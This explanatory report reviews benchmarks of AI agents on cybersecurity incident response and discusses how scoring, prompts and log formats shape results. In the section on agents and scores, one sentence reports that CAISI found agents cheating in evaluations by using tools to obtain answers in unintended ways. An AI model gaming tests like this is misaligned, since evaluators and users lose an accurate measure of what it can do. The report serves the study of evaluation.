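# How well AI models handle long, open-ended cybersecurity incident response

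## What incident response involves, and what makes a task long or open-ended

Incident response is the work of investigating a break-in to an organisation's computer systems, containing it, removing the attacker and restoring service. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the main US reference, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61, revision 3. It uses a legal definition of an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks security rules or threatens to. Examples include ransomware that locks a company's files and a phishing email that gives an attacker a working account.

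The guide replaced a 2012 edition. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were then relatively rare and narrow, and teams usually finished with them within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition leaves out detailed instructions because methods change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single document to cover them.

Organisations now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind Claude, GPT and Gemini, for some of this work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models with access to the files and command lines of real machines as increasingly common in security operations. It is still unclear how much of an incident such a model can handle alone, and how much a person must prepare for it first.

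### Who responds, and in what order

Incident handlers do the central work of confirming that something has happened, gathering evidence, limiting the damage and finding the cause. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems day to day and handles security alerts. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others hire a company to run one. Serious incidents also involve many other people. Executives may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service, lawyers join when a prosecution or lawsuit looks possible, and the owners of the affected systems know what must be restored first.

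Incident responders work from logs, the running records that computers and programs keep of events such as logins, program starts and network connections. People can read only a small fraction of the entries, so detection software sifts them and raises an alert, an automatic warning that some activity may be malicious. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* that some alerts arrive late, some are false positives (harmless activity treated as an attack), and some attacks set off no alert.

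When an alert arrives, an analyst triages it by deciding whether it is a real attack or a false alarm. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the analyst also estimate severity and urgency at this point. They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive, because no team has enough staff to do that.

Responders then establish the sequence of events, which machines each event affected, and the root cause. It is often hard to determine how far the break-in spread. Responders should look for traces on the machines they already suspect and on others the attacker could have reached. If this search is incomplete, the attacker may remain active indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching.

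Containment covers actions that stop an attacker from going further, such as disconnecting a machine or resetting an account. Remediation, most of which the NIST guide calls eradication, then removes what the attacker left, closes the way in and checks that the repair works. Its main target is the persistence mechanism, a change that lets an attacker keep access after a restart or a partial clean-up. Examples in MITRE's *Persistence* include added startup code and legitimate programs that the attacker has replaced or hijacked. Recovery, the last stage, means restoring systems from clean backups or rebuilding them, then confirming that they work and that nothing hostile came back with them. After an attack by a very skilled attacker, an organisation may have to replace the hardware.

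In practice, these stages can overlap, so a team may start recovering one system while still investigating another. Their goals can also conflict, because watching the attacker for longer teaches the team more but delays the return to normal. Some organisations steer an attacker into an isolated decoy system to collect evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may use the time to break into other machines.

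Analysts describe what attackers do using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. It lists attackers' goals, called tactics, and the methods for reaching them, called techniques. For example, lateral movement is the attempt to move through the victim's network, and exfiltration is the attempt to steal data. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems. Older papers have one tactic fewer because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" that spring, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April.

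### Agents, harnesses and scores

A language model by itself only produces text. To investigate anything, it has to work as an agent, repeatedly calling a tool such as a database or a command line, reading the result and deciding what to call next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. The same model can therefore get different scores in different harnesses.

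Scoring also requires ground truth, a record of what happened that testers compare with the agent's answers. Testers who stage an attack have this record from the start. In a real incident, it comes from analysis afterwards, so responders work without it. Recall is the share of what an agent should have found that it did find. An agent could reach perfect recall by flagging every line of the log, so recall means little without a count of false positives.

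A score can also be too high for reasons unrelated to skill. The model's training data may have contained the test's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Agents can also cheat by using their tools to get an answer in a way the testers did not intend. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found such cheating in its own evaluations.

### Four separate properties

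Together, "long" and "open-ended" describe at least four properties of a task, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

The number of steps is an unreliable measure of a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several measures, including tool calls, clock time and the amount of text processed, but doesn't settle on one. It calls a task long-horizon when the result depends on keeping track of earlier findings, respecting the links between steps or recovering from errors. It also separates the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, because repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. A run may therefore be long because the agent kept failing. Length also makes a task harder, because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and could never repair an error would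 complete a hundred-step task without fault only about 37% of the time. Agents that notice and fix their mistakes will do better.

In a guided investigation, the agent is given a specific question to answer from the evidence. In an open-ended investigation, it must decide what to look for and when it has finished. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security vendor, argues that a ready-made question leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is deciding what to ask, what data to pull and what to ignore. The agent also learns from the question that there is something to find, what form it takes and when the search can stop.

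Incident response tasks vary in how much guidance they start with. Threat hunting, which means searching logs for signs of attack without a specific question to answer, can start with no hint. An alert gives an investigation a starting point, though *SIR-Bench* (2026) warns that a grader may then credit an agent for repeating the alert when it has discovered nothing new. A person can also supply a plan instead of a question. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) breaks a hunt into a fixed sequence of smaller operations and contrasts this with free reasoning. Human teams similarly use playbooks, which are written steps for common kinds of incident, but no organisation can write one for every situation.

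Tasks also differ in whether the environment changes during the work. A saved set of logs stays the same, while on a live network the attacker keeps acting, employees keep working and new evidence comes in. SentinelLABS notes that attackers switch servers in the middle of a campaign, and argues that tests without time, change and feedback will always understate the difficulty. Cai and colleagues add that several teams respond to a large attack at once, on tasks that depend on one another. Even a short task can have a changing environment, such as a single decision about one machine that must be made within five minutes.

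The remaining property is authority, which is whether the agent may act or only report. A person can check a report before anything happens. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to name the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, so permission to investigate does not include permission to intervene. Authority also changes what a tester has to check. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the tester has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A few actions can matter more than all the others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which the agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

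### One break-in, posed four ways

In an invented example, an attacker uses a stolen password to log in from abroad to a bookkeeper's office computer at a freight company at 02:14 on a Monday. The attacker finds an administrator's password in a saved file on that computer and uses it at 02:40 to open a session on the company's file server. At 03:05 the attacker sets up a scheduled task on the server that will reopen the connection every night. Between 03:40 and 04:20 the attacker copies 6 gigabytes of customer contracts to an outside storage service. The only alert, about the foreign login, appears at 03:10.

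An examiner could turn the case into a short multiple-choice question. The examiner would describe a login from a country where the bookkeeper has never worked, followed by an administrator's session on the file server, and ask whether the second event shows reconnaissance, lateral movement, exfiltration or impact. The model needs to know what these tactics are, but it doesn't have to find the two events among millions because someone else has already done that. A model that guesses at random will be right about a quarter of the time.

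Now suppose an agent gets a week of logs from every machine and has to find the internet address from which the intruder on the file server first entered the network. The agent now has to search. It must work out which tables hold the logins, find the session on the server, trace it back to the bookkeeper's computer, see who was connected to that computer at 02:40 and read off the address. Each query depends on the one before, so an early mistake leads to a wrong address. But the agent already knows from the question that there was an intruder, that the intruder reached the file server and that the answer is a single address. It doesn't have to find out whether any data left the company.

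The task becomes more open-ended when the agent is given only the 03:10 alert and told to find out what happened, with no specific question to answer. It must form its own questions and judge what is normal. Some harmless activity could look hostile, because a sales manager on holiday logged in from the same country that weekend and the nightly backup sends out far more data than the thief did. The investigation also has no defined end. An agent that has traced the login, the move to the server and the theft has an account that looks complete, so it may well stop before finding the scheduled task that lets the attacker back in. Its recall is then three out of four. If it also reports the manager and the backup as hostile, two of its five findings are false positives. If the agent isn't given the alert either, the task becomes threat hunting.

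In the live version it is 03:10, the alert has just appeared, and the agent is allowed to disconnect machines and reset accounts. The agent does not know that the attacker will start stealing contracts at 03:40. Disconnecting the file server now would prevent the theft, but the night shift loads its lorries from lists on that server, and the only evidence so far is one odd login. Resetting only the bookkeeper's password is also risky, because the attacker would keep the administrator's password and the scheduled task, and might guess that someone is watching. In this version the agent's choices also change the facts, so two agents that start from the same minute can end up with different incidents. The tester therefore can't rely on a fixed answer sheet and has to examine the state of the network afterwards.

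| Version | Steps | Question supplied | Environment changes | Agent may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One | Yes, with the possible answers | No | No |
| Question over logs | Several linked queries | Yes | No | No |
| Investigation with no question | As many as the agent judges necessary | No | No | No |
| Live case | As many as time allows | No | Yes | Yes |

### The claim under examination

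The claim is that models do much worse on long, open-ended security tasks than on short, well-defined ones. "The gap" refers to this difference in results. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) conclude in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* that current models are poorly suited to open-ended threat hunting, despite strong results on curated security questions. Wang and colleagues report that agents reliably find the problems that alerts expose, but struggle to search a machine for intrusions that raised no alert and to plan a complete repair.

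Measuring the gap takes some care because the versions do not share a scale. Blind guessing earns 25% on the four-option question and almost nothing in the open investigation. Explaining the gap is harder because more than one property changes from one version to the next. Between the question over logs and the open investigation, the question disappears and the number of steps grows. Between the open investigation and the live case, the environment starts to change and the agent gains authority. The same problem occurs outside incident response. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, rated tasks for "messiness" separately from the time they take people, but found that the two rise together and had very few short tasks that were also very messy. The cause of the gap matters to a security team because an experienced analyst with a list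 of things to check could close much of it if the problem is the missing question, but the list will not help much if the problem is the moving attacker.

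## Short tests with a fixed answer

Leading models now answer general security quizzes almost perfectly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both get about 96% on CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from security standards and similar documents. Models score much lower on short tests in which they have to interpret evidence from an attack, even though they don't have to find that evidence themselves.

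### Exams on threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is knowledge about attackers and their methods. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology released CTIBench in 2024 to test it, with five kinds of question built from public standards and threat reports. SentinelLABS compares it to a certification exam, because the model answers each question once and in isolation. Berriche and colleagues ran CTIBench again on ten newer models, with these results for two of them:

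| Task | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about threats | 2,500 | 78.5% | 84.1% |
| Match a software flaw to the type of weakness behind it | 1,000 | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Estimate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 | 1,000 | off by 1.02 on average | off by 0.81 on average |
| List the attack techniques in a report | 60 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Name the group behind an attack | 50 | 70% | 82% |

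The very low scores for listing techniques are partly due to how answers are marked. Berriche and colleagues mark each answer as right or wrong, whereas the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) uses a measure that gives partial credit. On a similar task in AthenaBench, a later benchmark, the same two models score 66% and 79%. Contamination may have inflated the higher CTIBench scores, because most of that benchmark's material dates from 2024.

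Berriche and colleagues audited eight security benchmarks and found that the marking software alone could move a score by more than 80 percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one quiz because the software capped answers at five tokens (word fragments), below the minimum the model's online service accepts, so every request failed. With a higher limit it scored 81.4%. Another model, Gemma-4, got 100% on CTIBench's weakness-matching task because the software left out 998 unreadable answers and scored only the other two. An automated check of 998 suspicious questions also confirmed 238 errors in the official answers. A lead of a few points on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

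### Reading malware records and threat reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, is closer to an analyst's daily work. For each of 609 multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options, the model reads a record of what a malicious program did on an isolated Windows machine, including the processes it started and its network traffic. Another 588 questions cover 45 published threat reports, which the model sees as page images. Several options can be correct, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others.

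Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat report questions correctly. Random guessing would get roughly 1–4% and 2–3% right, respectively. The malware range was originally 15–28%, as Cyber Security News reported, but Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025 after a Microsoft team found a bug in the code. The models they tested are older than GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores don't show what models can do in late 2026.

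All-or-nothing marking makes the models look weaker than they are. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole question right only about 33% of the time. Cutting the malware records down to their most important fields made no statistically significant difference, so the amount of text does not seem to have been the main difficulty. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained less here than they do in mathematics and coding.

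A model can look much better when it gets credit for each question than when it must answer every question in a scenario correctly. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 led eleven models on medium-hard malware analysis, answering an average of 80.51% of questions correctly per scenario. But in one group of four easy scenarios, it answered every question correctly in only two.

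### AuditBench: four tasks on selected logs

Researchers at Google, the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley built AuditBench from 51 scenarios of system audit logs, which record low-level events such as a program reading a file or opening a connection (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*). They staged 25 scenarios on their own machines and took the other 26 from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US military research agency. Fifteen of the 51 contain only harmless activity.

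In alert triage, the model decides whether the logs behind an alert show a real attack. In the other three tasks it looks for one kind of activity and must give details that a program can check:

- For persistence, it names the method and the time.
- For lateral movement, it gives the time of the connection and the machine the attacker reached.
- For data exfiltration, it identifies the stolen file and when it left.

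The model doesn't search for the relevant period. For most of the DARPA attacks, the researchers kept only the 20 seconds of log around the event. Their software then split each log into chunks and showed the model one chunk at a time.

The table combines results from both halves of the benchmark. All the tests used a compact log format and the researchers' improved prompt. Each cell gives the share of attacks the model found, followed by its false positives.

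| Model | Alert triage | Persistence | Lateral movement | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10; 9% | 5 of 9; 3 | 2 of 24; 3 | 7 of 7; 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10; 7% | 7 of 9; 8 | 5 of 24; 12 | 5 of 7; 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10; 81% | 8 of 9; 42 | 11 of 24; 45 | 7 of 7; 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10; 80% | 7 of 9; 25 | 12 of 24; 41 | 7 of 7; 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10; 14% | 4 of 9; 18 | 5 of 24; 19 | 3 of 7; 5 |

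For triage, the percentage is the share of 166 harmless chunks that the model flagged. For the other tasks, the table gives the number of false positives because the rates are misleadingly small. Each task has more than 70,000 log lines, almost all harmless, so the rate never exceeds 0.06%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42 false positives on persistence are a tiny share of the lines, but only 8 of its 50 reports were correct.

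Lateral movement was the hardest task, and no model found more than half of the cases. Models did best on exfiltration, where GPT-5 found all seven thefts and raised three false alarms. The two Gemini models' perfect triage scores mean little, because flagging any chunk of an attack counts as catching it. A model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch a three-chunk attack 99% of the time.

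Anand and colleagues examined 19 false positives that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on suspicious-sounding names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Four of the 19 involved activity that a security team might reasonably want to investigate, such as turning off system integrity checks, although the dataset's creators labelled it harmless.

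### What false alarms do to a queue of alerts

False alarms matter so much because real attacks make up a small share of most alert queues. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts and 10 are real. On the DARPA half of the triage task, GPT-5 caught all five attacks and flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks, a false positive rate of 8.3%. At those rates it would flag all 10 real attacks and about 82 of the 990 false alarms:

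10 × 100% = 10 real attacks flagged

990 × 8.3% ≈ 82 false alarms flagged

10 ÷ (10 + 82) ≈ 11% of flagged alerts are real

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its false positive rate of 80%, would raise 792 false alarms, and only about one in 80 flagged alerts would be real. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flagged alerts to be real.

GPT-5's result would still be useful if a person checked the alerts it flagged, because that person would read 92 alerts instead of 1,000 and miss no real attacks. The same result would be much less acceptable if the model could disconnect machines by itself, because it would disconnect about eight harmless ones for every real attack.

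The calculation treats one chunk of log as one alert, which favors the model. Anand and colleagues count each attack once but count a false alarm for every harmless chunk flagged. The harmless DARPA scenarios average 14.5 chunks each, so a model has many chances to raise a false alarm about the same alert. GPT-5's 12 false alarms could all have come from one of the ten scenarios or been spread across all ten. The detection rate is uncertain too, because a model that caught 60% of attacks would still catch five out of five about 8% of the time.

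### Prompts, log formats and model size

Anand and colleagues also varied the instructions. In their second prompt, they described typical attacker methods in more detail and named some harmless activity to ignore. They also told the model to weigh the evidence for and against before rating each finding as low, medium or high suspicion, of which only "high" counted as an attack.

The comparison of prompts used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the attacks and raises few false alarms. It covered four models and left out GPT-5 because of its cost. On compact logs, the second prompt raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 0.12 to 0.58 for persistence and from 0.12 to 0.62 for exfiltration. The other three models also improved on both tasks. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Results on triage were less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0.17 to 0.45, while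 Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

Part of the improvement may not carry over to new cases. The researchers wrote the second prompt after studying false alarms in some of the scenarios they then used to test it. The prompt also gave the model knowledge that an analyst would otherwise have to supply, such as which files matter and what theft tends to look like.

Wording can still matter for newer models. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that one extra sentence explaining how the testers graded malware cleanup raised Claude Opus 5.5's first-attempt success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%. The same sentence barely helped Claude Mythos 5.1, whose rate went from 53.3% to 53.9%.

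The compact log format lists which program did what to which file, program or connection, and leaves out much of the repetition. In one scenario it reduced 1.78 million lines to 3,189. Llama 4 Maverick did better with compact logs on all four tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with the original logs on all four. Gemini's F1 score for persistence was 1.00 with the original logs and 0.47 with the compact ones. These comparisons use only six to ten scenarios per task, and the lateral movement set contains a single attack.

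A model's score also depends partly on the size of the chunks that the evidence is split into beforehand. In the exfiltration tests, both Gemini models found all five staged thefts in chunks of 400 lines, the default for compact logs, but only two or three in chunks of 200, 800 or 1,600 lines. Anand and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable across chunk sizes, but these results are an exception.

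Larger models were not always better. On the researchers' own scenarios in compact form, the best of the three smaller models beat the better of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every task except exfiltration. For persistence, the smaller model's F1 score was 0.80 and the larger model's was 0.57. This comparison slightly favours the smaller models, because it compares the best of three with the best of two. With the original logs, a larger model came first on three of the four tasks. The results support trying a cheap model before paying for an expensive one, but they don't show that size is unimportant.

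### Newer models on short tasks

All five AuditBench models date from 2025. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SecLog-Bench*, tested newer ones in May and June 2026 on a task that is short and still far from solved. The model receives a selection of log entries from an attack, already matched up across three kinds of log. It must choose one of four labels:

- The attacker is only preparing or probing.
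- The attack is running.
- The attack has had a visible result.
- The evidence is insufficient to tell.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 44.44%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 37.50%. GPT-5.4 scored 33.33%, and random guessing would score 25%. Every model gave a definite stage in at least half of the cases with insufficient evidence. They also often missed visible results, such as stolen data in a server's reply.

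The models sometimes chose the correct label through unsound reasoning. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers, 42% met the researchers' standard for reliable reasoning, compared with 82% of GPT-5.4's. In one case Sonnet correctly chose "running" but treated the start of new processes as proof that the attacker's commands had run, even though the log contained no such commands.

The low scores probably aren't due to careless labelling, because two human reviewers, working independently, agreed on 92% of the labels. But the researchers limited the length of the models' answers and left reasoning settings at their defaults, so the same models might score higher with more reasoning.

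The newest models also do well at finding and patching software bugs, another well-defined security task. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), the top model, listed as Wonder, scored 80.36% as of 5 November 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both scored about 78%. Fixing a bug is different from interpreting an attacker's traces, so these scores can't substitute for the missing results on AuditBench or SecLog-Bench. Models have nearly solved some short tasks and barely beat guessing on others, so the size of the gap between short tasks and open-ended incident response depends heavily on which short task is used for comparison.

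### What these tests leave out

SentinelLABS reviewed CyberSOCEval, CTIBench and two other benchmarks and found that none of them measures the results that matter to a security team, such as how long it takes to detect and contain an attack and repair the damage. In multiple-choice tests such as CyberSOCEval, wrong answers have no real consequences, and the model cannot get more data before answering. SentinelLABS wants tests that penalise a model for ignoring important signals and give credit for "I don't know, let me check".

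SentinelOne, the vendor behind SentinelLABS, may benefit if customers doubt the scores that AI developers publish. SentinelLABS's main objection is still sound, and Deason and colleagues concede that multiple choice is an imperfect substitute for work in which a system must write its own answers and decide when to act. But SentinelLABS goes too far when its summary claims that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models. In CyberSOCEval, language models only helped write the questions, which human experts checked, and an ordinary program marks the answers.

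AuditBench avoids some of these problems because it counts false alarms and, except in triage, makes the model identify the activity on its own. But the researchers still choose the logs, so a model could score well without being able to find the right machine or the right 20 seconds by itself. SentinelLABS reviewed four benchmarks and considers Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench the closest of them to real work, because the agent has to query a database for evidence.

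## Guided investigations: answering questions from security logs

The second version of the freight company's break-in was a guided investigation, in which the agent had to trace the intruder's internet address. On three such tests, the best published scores are 0.61 out of 1, 94% and 82%. These scores aren't comparable, because each test gives the agent a different amount of help. The model that scored 94% could also earn half the points on that test without seeing any logs.

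### How Microsoft built ExCyTIn-Bench

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. The company has a working account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with simulated everyday activity. Each attack copied a real one, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign or a 2024 email fraud. The shortest lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days.

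The logs fill 57 tables covering sign-ins, emails, program starts, network traffic and alerts. The agent works on one attack at a time, in a database that averages 45 tables and about 365,000 rows. Excluding one very large attack, the average number of rows is about 115,000.

The researchers first gave a language model all the details of an attack and asked it to write questions, but the questions were generic and some had no single right answer. They then drew each attack as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is either an alert or an entity, which is something named in an alert, such as a user account, machine, file or internet address. A line joins each alert to every entity named in it, so two alerts about the same account are connected through that account. Human analysts work in much the same way, taking an account or address from one alert and looking for other events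 that involve it.

The software then produces each question in four steps:

1. It picks two alerts, one as the start and one as the end.
2. From the starting alert, it takes two entities that are as far as possible from the end alert. These become the background to the question.
3. From the end alert, it takes one entity that is as far as possible from the start. This is the answer.
4. A language model writes a question that describes the background and asks for the answer.

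The shortest path through the graph serves as a reference solution, though the agent may reach the answer by another route. This method could generate up to 7,542 questions. The researchers chose 589 for the test, with 11 to 100 for each attack.

One question describes a sign-in from an anonymous internet address on 17 July 2024 and asks which account was involved in a suspicious inbox rule. The answer must be the account's security identifier, a long code that Windows uses for accounts. The reference solution is to find the user's ID in the sign-in record and then use it to look up the code.

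GPT-4o needed 16 turns to find the answer. Agents start without a description of the database, so it began by listing the tables. Its first search used a column name that didn't exist. After finding the right name, it searched for the exact second of the sign-in, got nothing and widened the search to the whole day. It then worked through two tables of email records and several alert tables before it found the code.

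On each turn, the agent either sends an SQL query to the database or submits its answer. A query returns at most 15 rows, so the agent can't simply read a whole table. In the main experiment, the agent scores zero if it hasn't submitted an answer within 25 turns.

### How partial credit works

A correct answer earns 1 point. If the answer is wrong, the grader adds up partial credit for any intermediate results it contains from the reference solution. The result just before the final answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the next one back earns 0.064.

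Suppose, in an invented case, that the solution is to find the user who signed in, then the email that user opened, then the machine on which the attachment ran, and finally the account the attacker used on that machine. The scores would be:

| What the submitted answer contains | Score |
|---|---|
| The right account | 1 |
| The wrong account, but the right machine | 0.4 |
| The wrong account, but the right machine and email | 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56 |
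| The wrong account, but the right machine, email and user | 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624 |
| Only the right user | 0.064 |

A wrong answer can earn at most two thirds of a point, however long the solution is. The grader scores only what the agent submitted, so an agent that found the right machine but left it out of its answer gets no credit for finding it.

An average score of 0.6 could therefore mean that only about a third of the answers were right, if every wrong answer earned 0.4. In practice, partial credit seems to have added little. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.825 on the 57 questions about the email fraud, which matches 47 correct answers and no partial credit. Its 0.764 on the smallest attack matches eight correct answers out of eleven and partial credit of 0.4 on one other.

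GPT-4o grades the answers, so SentinelLABS's complaint about language models evaluating other language models applies to this test. The grading is also generous. If the agent submits two internet addresses and only one is right, the answer counts as correct, on the grounds that narrowing the search to two would still help an analyst. But Wu and colleagues checked 163 results by hand, 132 of which contained a submitted answer, and agreed with GPT-4o every time. Each answer is a single name, number or code, so it is easy to grade.

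### Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench

Opus 4.5 has the highest score in Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench*, at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting, at 0.582. Both results were added to the paper's code repository on 25 November 2025. The table shows how scores rose over the preceding year and a half, and how each model did on the two attacks where the best score was lowest and highest.

| Model | Released | All questions | Phishing-led intrusion | Email fraud |
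|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.293 | 0.273 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.338 | 0.295 | 0.474 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.368 | 0.362 | 0.568 |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | 0.344 | 0.320 | 0.509 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.487 | 0.481 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | November 2025 | 0.582 | 0.506 | 0.779 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.606 | 0.491 | 0.825 |

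The best score roughly doubled between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. These results are now a year old, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. *DiagChain* (August 2026), another benchmark, still says strong models have much room to improve on ExCyTIn-Bench, but it bases this on the same paper.

Some of the improvement seems to come from reasoning longer before acting. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported a score of 56.2% for GPT-5 on high reasoning and said that lower settings reduced performance by nearly 19%. However, Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning level on another log analysis task and found that extra reasoning often raised the cost without improving the result.

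Much of the difficulty lies in using an unfamiliar database. Models that wrote more successful queries also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86. This doesn't prove that bad queries cause the low scores, because a better model is likely to be better at both writing queries and interpreting evidence. But it is consistent with GPT-4o's run on the inbox question, where much of the work was finding out what the tables and columns contained. An analyst familiar with the company's logs would already know this.

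Scores did not fall steadily as the path through the graph got longer. Averaged over the models in the paper, they were 0.347 for paths of length 1, 0.249 for length 3, 0.237 for length 5 and 0.328 for length 7. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longest paths may have shortcuts that the graph doesn't include, and note that only 31 questions had a path of length 7. The individual attacks don't show a clear pattern either. Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on the email fraud and 0.545 on an attack on financial software, although neither has a path longer than 3.

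Most of these investigations are short. Seven in ten questions have a path of length 3, which runs from the first alert to an entity it shares with the second alert, then to the second alert, then to the answer. The agent has to connect only two alerts. Results on such questions can't show how a model would handle a case that takes dozens of linked steps.

### What the alerts and the question give away

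Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench starts from one alert and ends at something mentioned in an alert, so the questions can't cover attacker actions that set off no alert. The agent can also read the alert tables, which contain much of what it needs.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing the database and testing GPT-4o again, this time with 15 turns:

| Logs available to GPT-4o | One attack | Full 44 days |
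|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did best when it had only the alerts. The raw logs, where an analyst would look for activity that the detection software missed, mostly hindered it. Because the questions come from the alert tables, this result is weak evidence about whether raw logs help in a real investigation.

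When the alerts were available, the agent scored almost as well searching all 44 days of logs (14.3 million rows) as it did searching the logs for a single attack (365,000 rows on average). Wu and colleagues explain that the questions tend to include when things happened, so the agent can ignore most of the extra data. An agent with no question would have to work out the relevant hours itself.

The experiment used only GPT-4o, a weak model by current standards. GPT-4o scored much higher, 0.563, when given worked examples and up to three scored attempts, so its low scores partly reflect the basic set-up. A newer model might also handle the raw logs better.

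The published scores are probably not inflated much by models having seen the test in training. Wu and colleagues argue that the test was too new to be in the training data. That argument gets weaker with each new model, because the questions and answers are now public. Microsoft also uses the benchmark to find weaknesses in its own security models, which could make those models better at the test than at investigation in general.

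Training on a few attacks may not carry over to others. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 253 successful runs, leaving out two attacks. Its score fell from 0.293 to 0.241 on one of those attacks and from 0.364 to 0.091 on the other. The second drop reflects a fall from four correct answers to one, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Boss of the SOC

Boss of the SOC is a competition for human analysts run by Splunk, a company that sells software for searching logs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave AI agents the first version, which Splunk made public in 2017. That version covers two incidents at a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises: an attack that defaced its website and a Cerber ransomware infection. It has 31 scored questions, worth 10,300 points in total.

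The agents could search the Splunk logs as often as their budget allowed. They could also run code and make a limited number of outside lookups, such as five web searches per question. The researchers filtered the lookups to block published solutions.

After a wrong answer, the agent sees a hint and can try again, but each hint deducts points from its score. If a question were worth 500 points and its first hint deducted 50, an agent that answered correctly on the second attempt would earn 450. An agent that never finds the answer earns no points.

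For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent also receives the correct answers to the earlier questions they depend on. For example, an agent that failed to identify the attacker's server could still start the next question with the right server, so its mistakes don't build up as they would in a real case. For this reason, Kassianik and colleagues describe the task as closer to follow-up analysis than to reconstructing an incident from scratch.

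Claude Opus 4.8 earned the most points in the June and July 2026 runs, at 93.9%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%, Claude Fable 5 88.4% and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, 87.1%. Each result is an average of three runs. Opus 4.8 lost about 133 points to hints and 500 to questions it never answered correctly. It made far fewer tool calls than the DeepSeek models, which scored below 80%.

The dependent questions remained harder than the rest even when the models were given the earlier answers. Opus 4.8 earned 96.3% of the points on the eight independent questions and 93.4% on the 23 dependent ones. GPT-5.5's score dropped more, from 89.7% to 79.5%.

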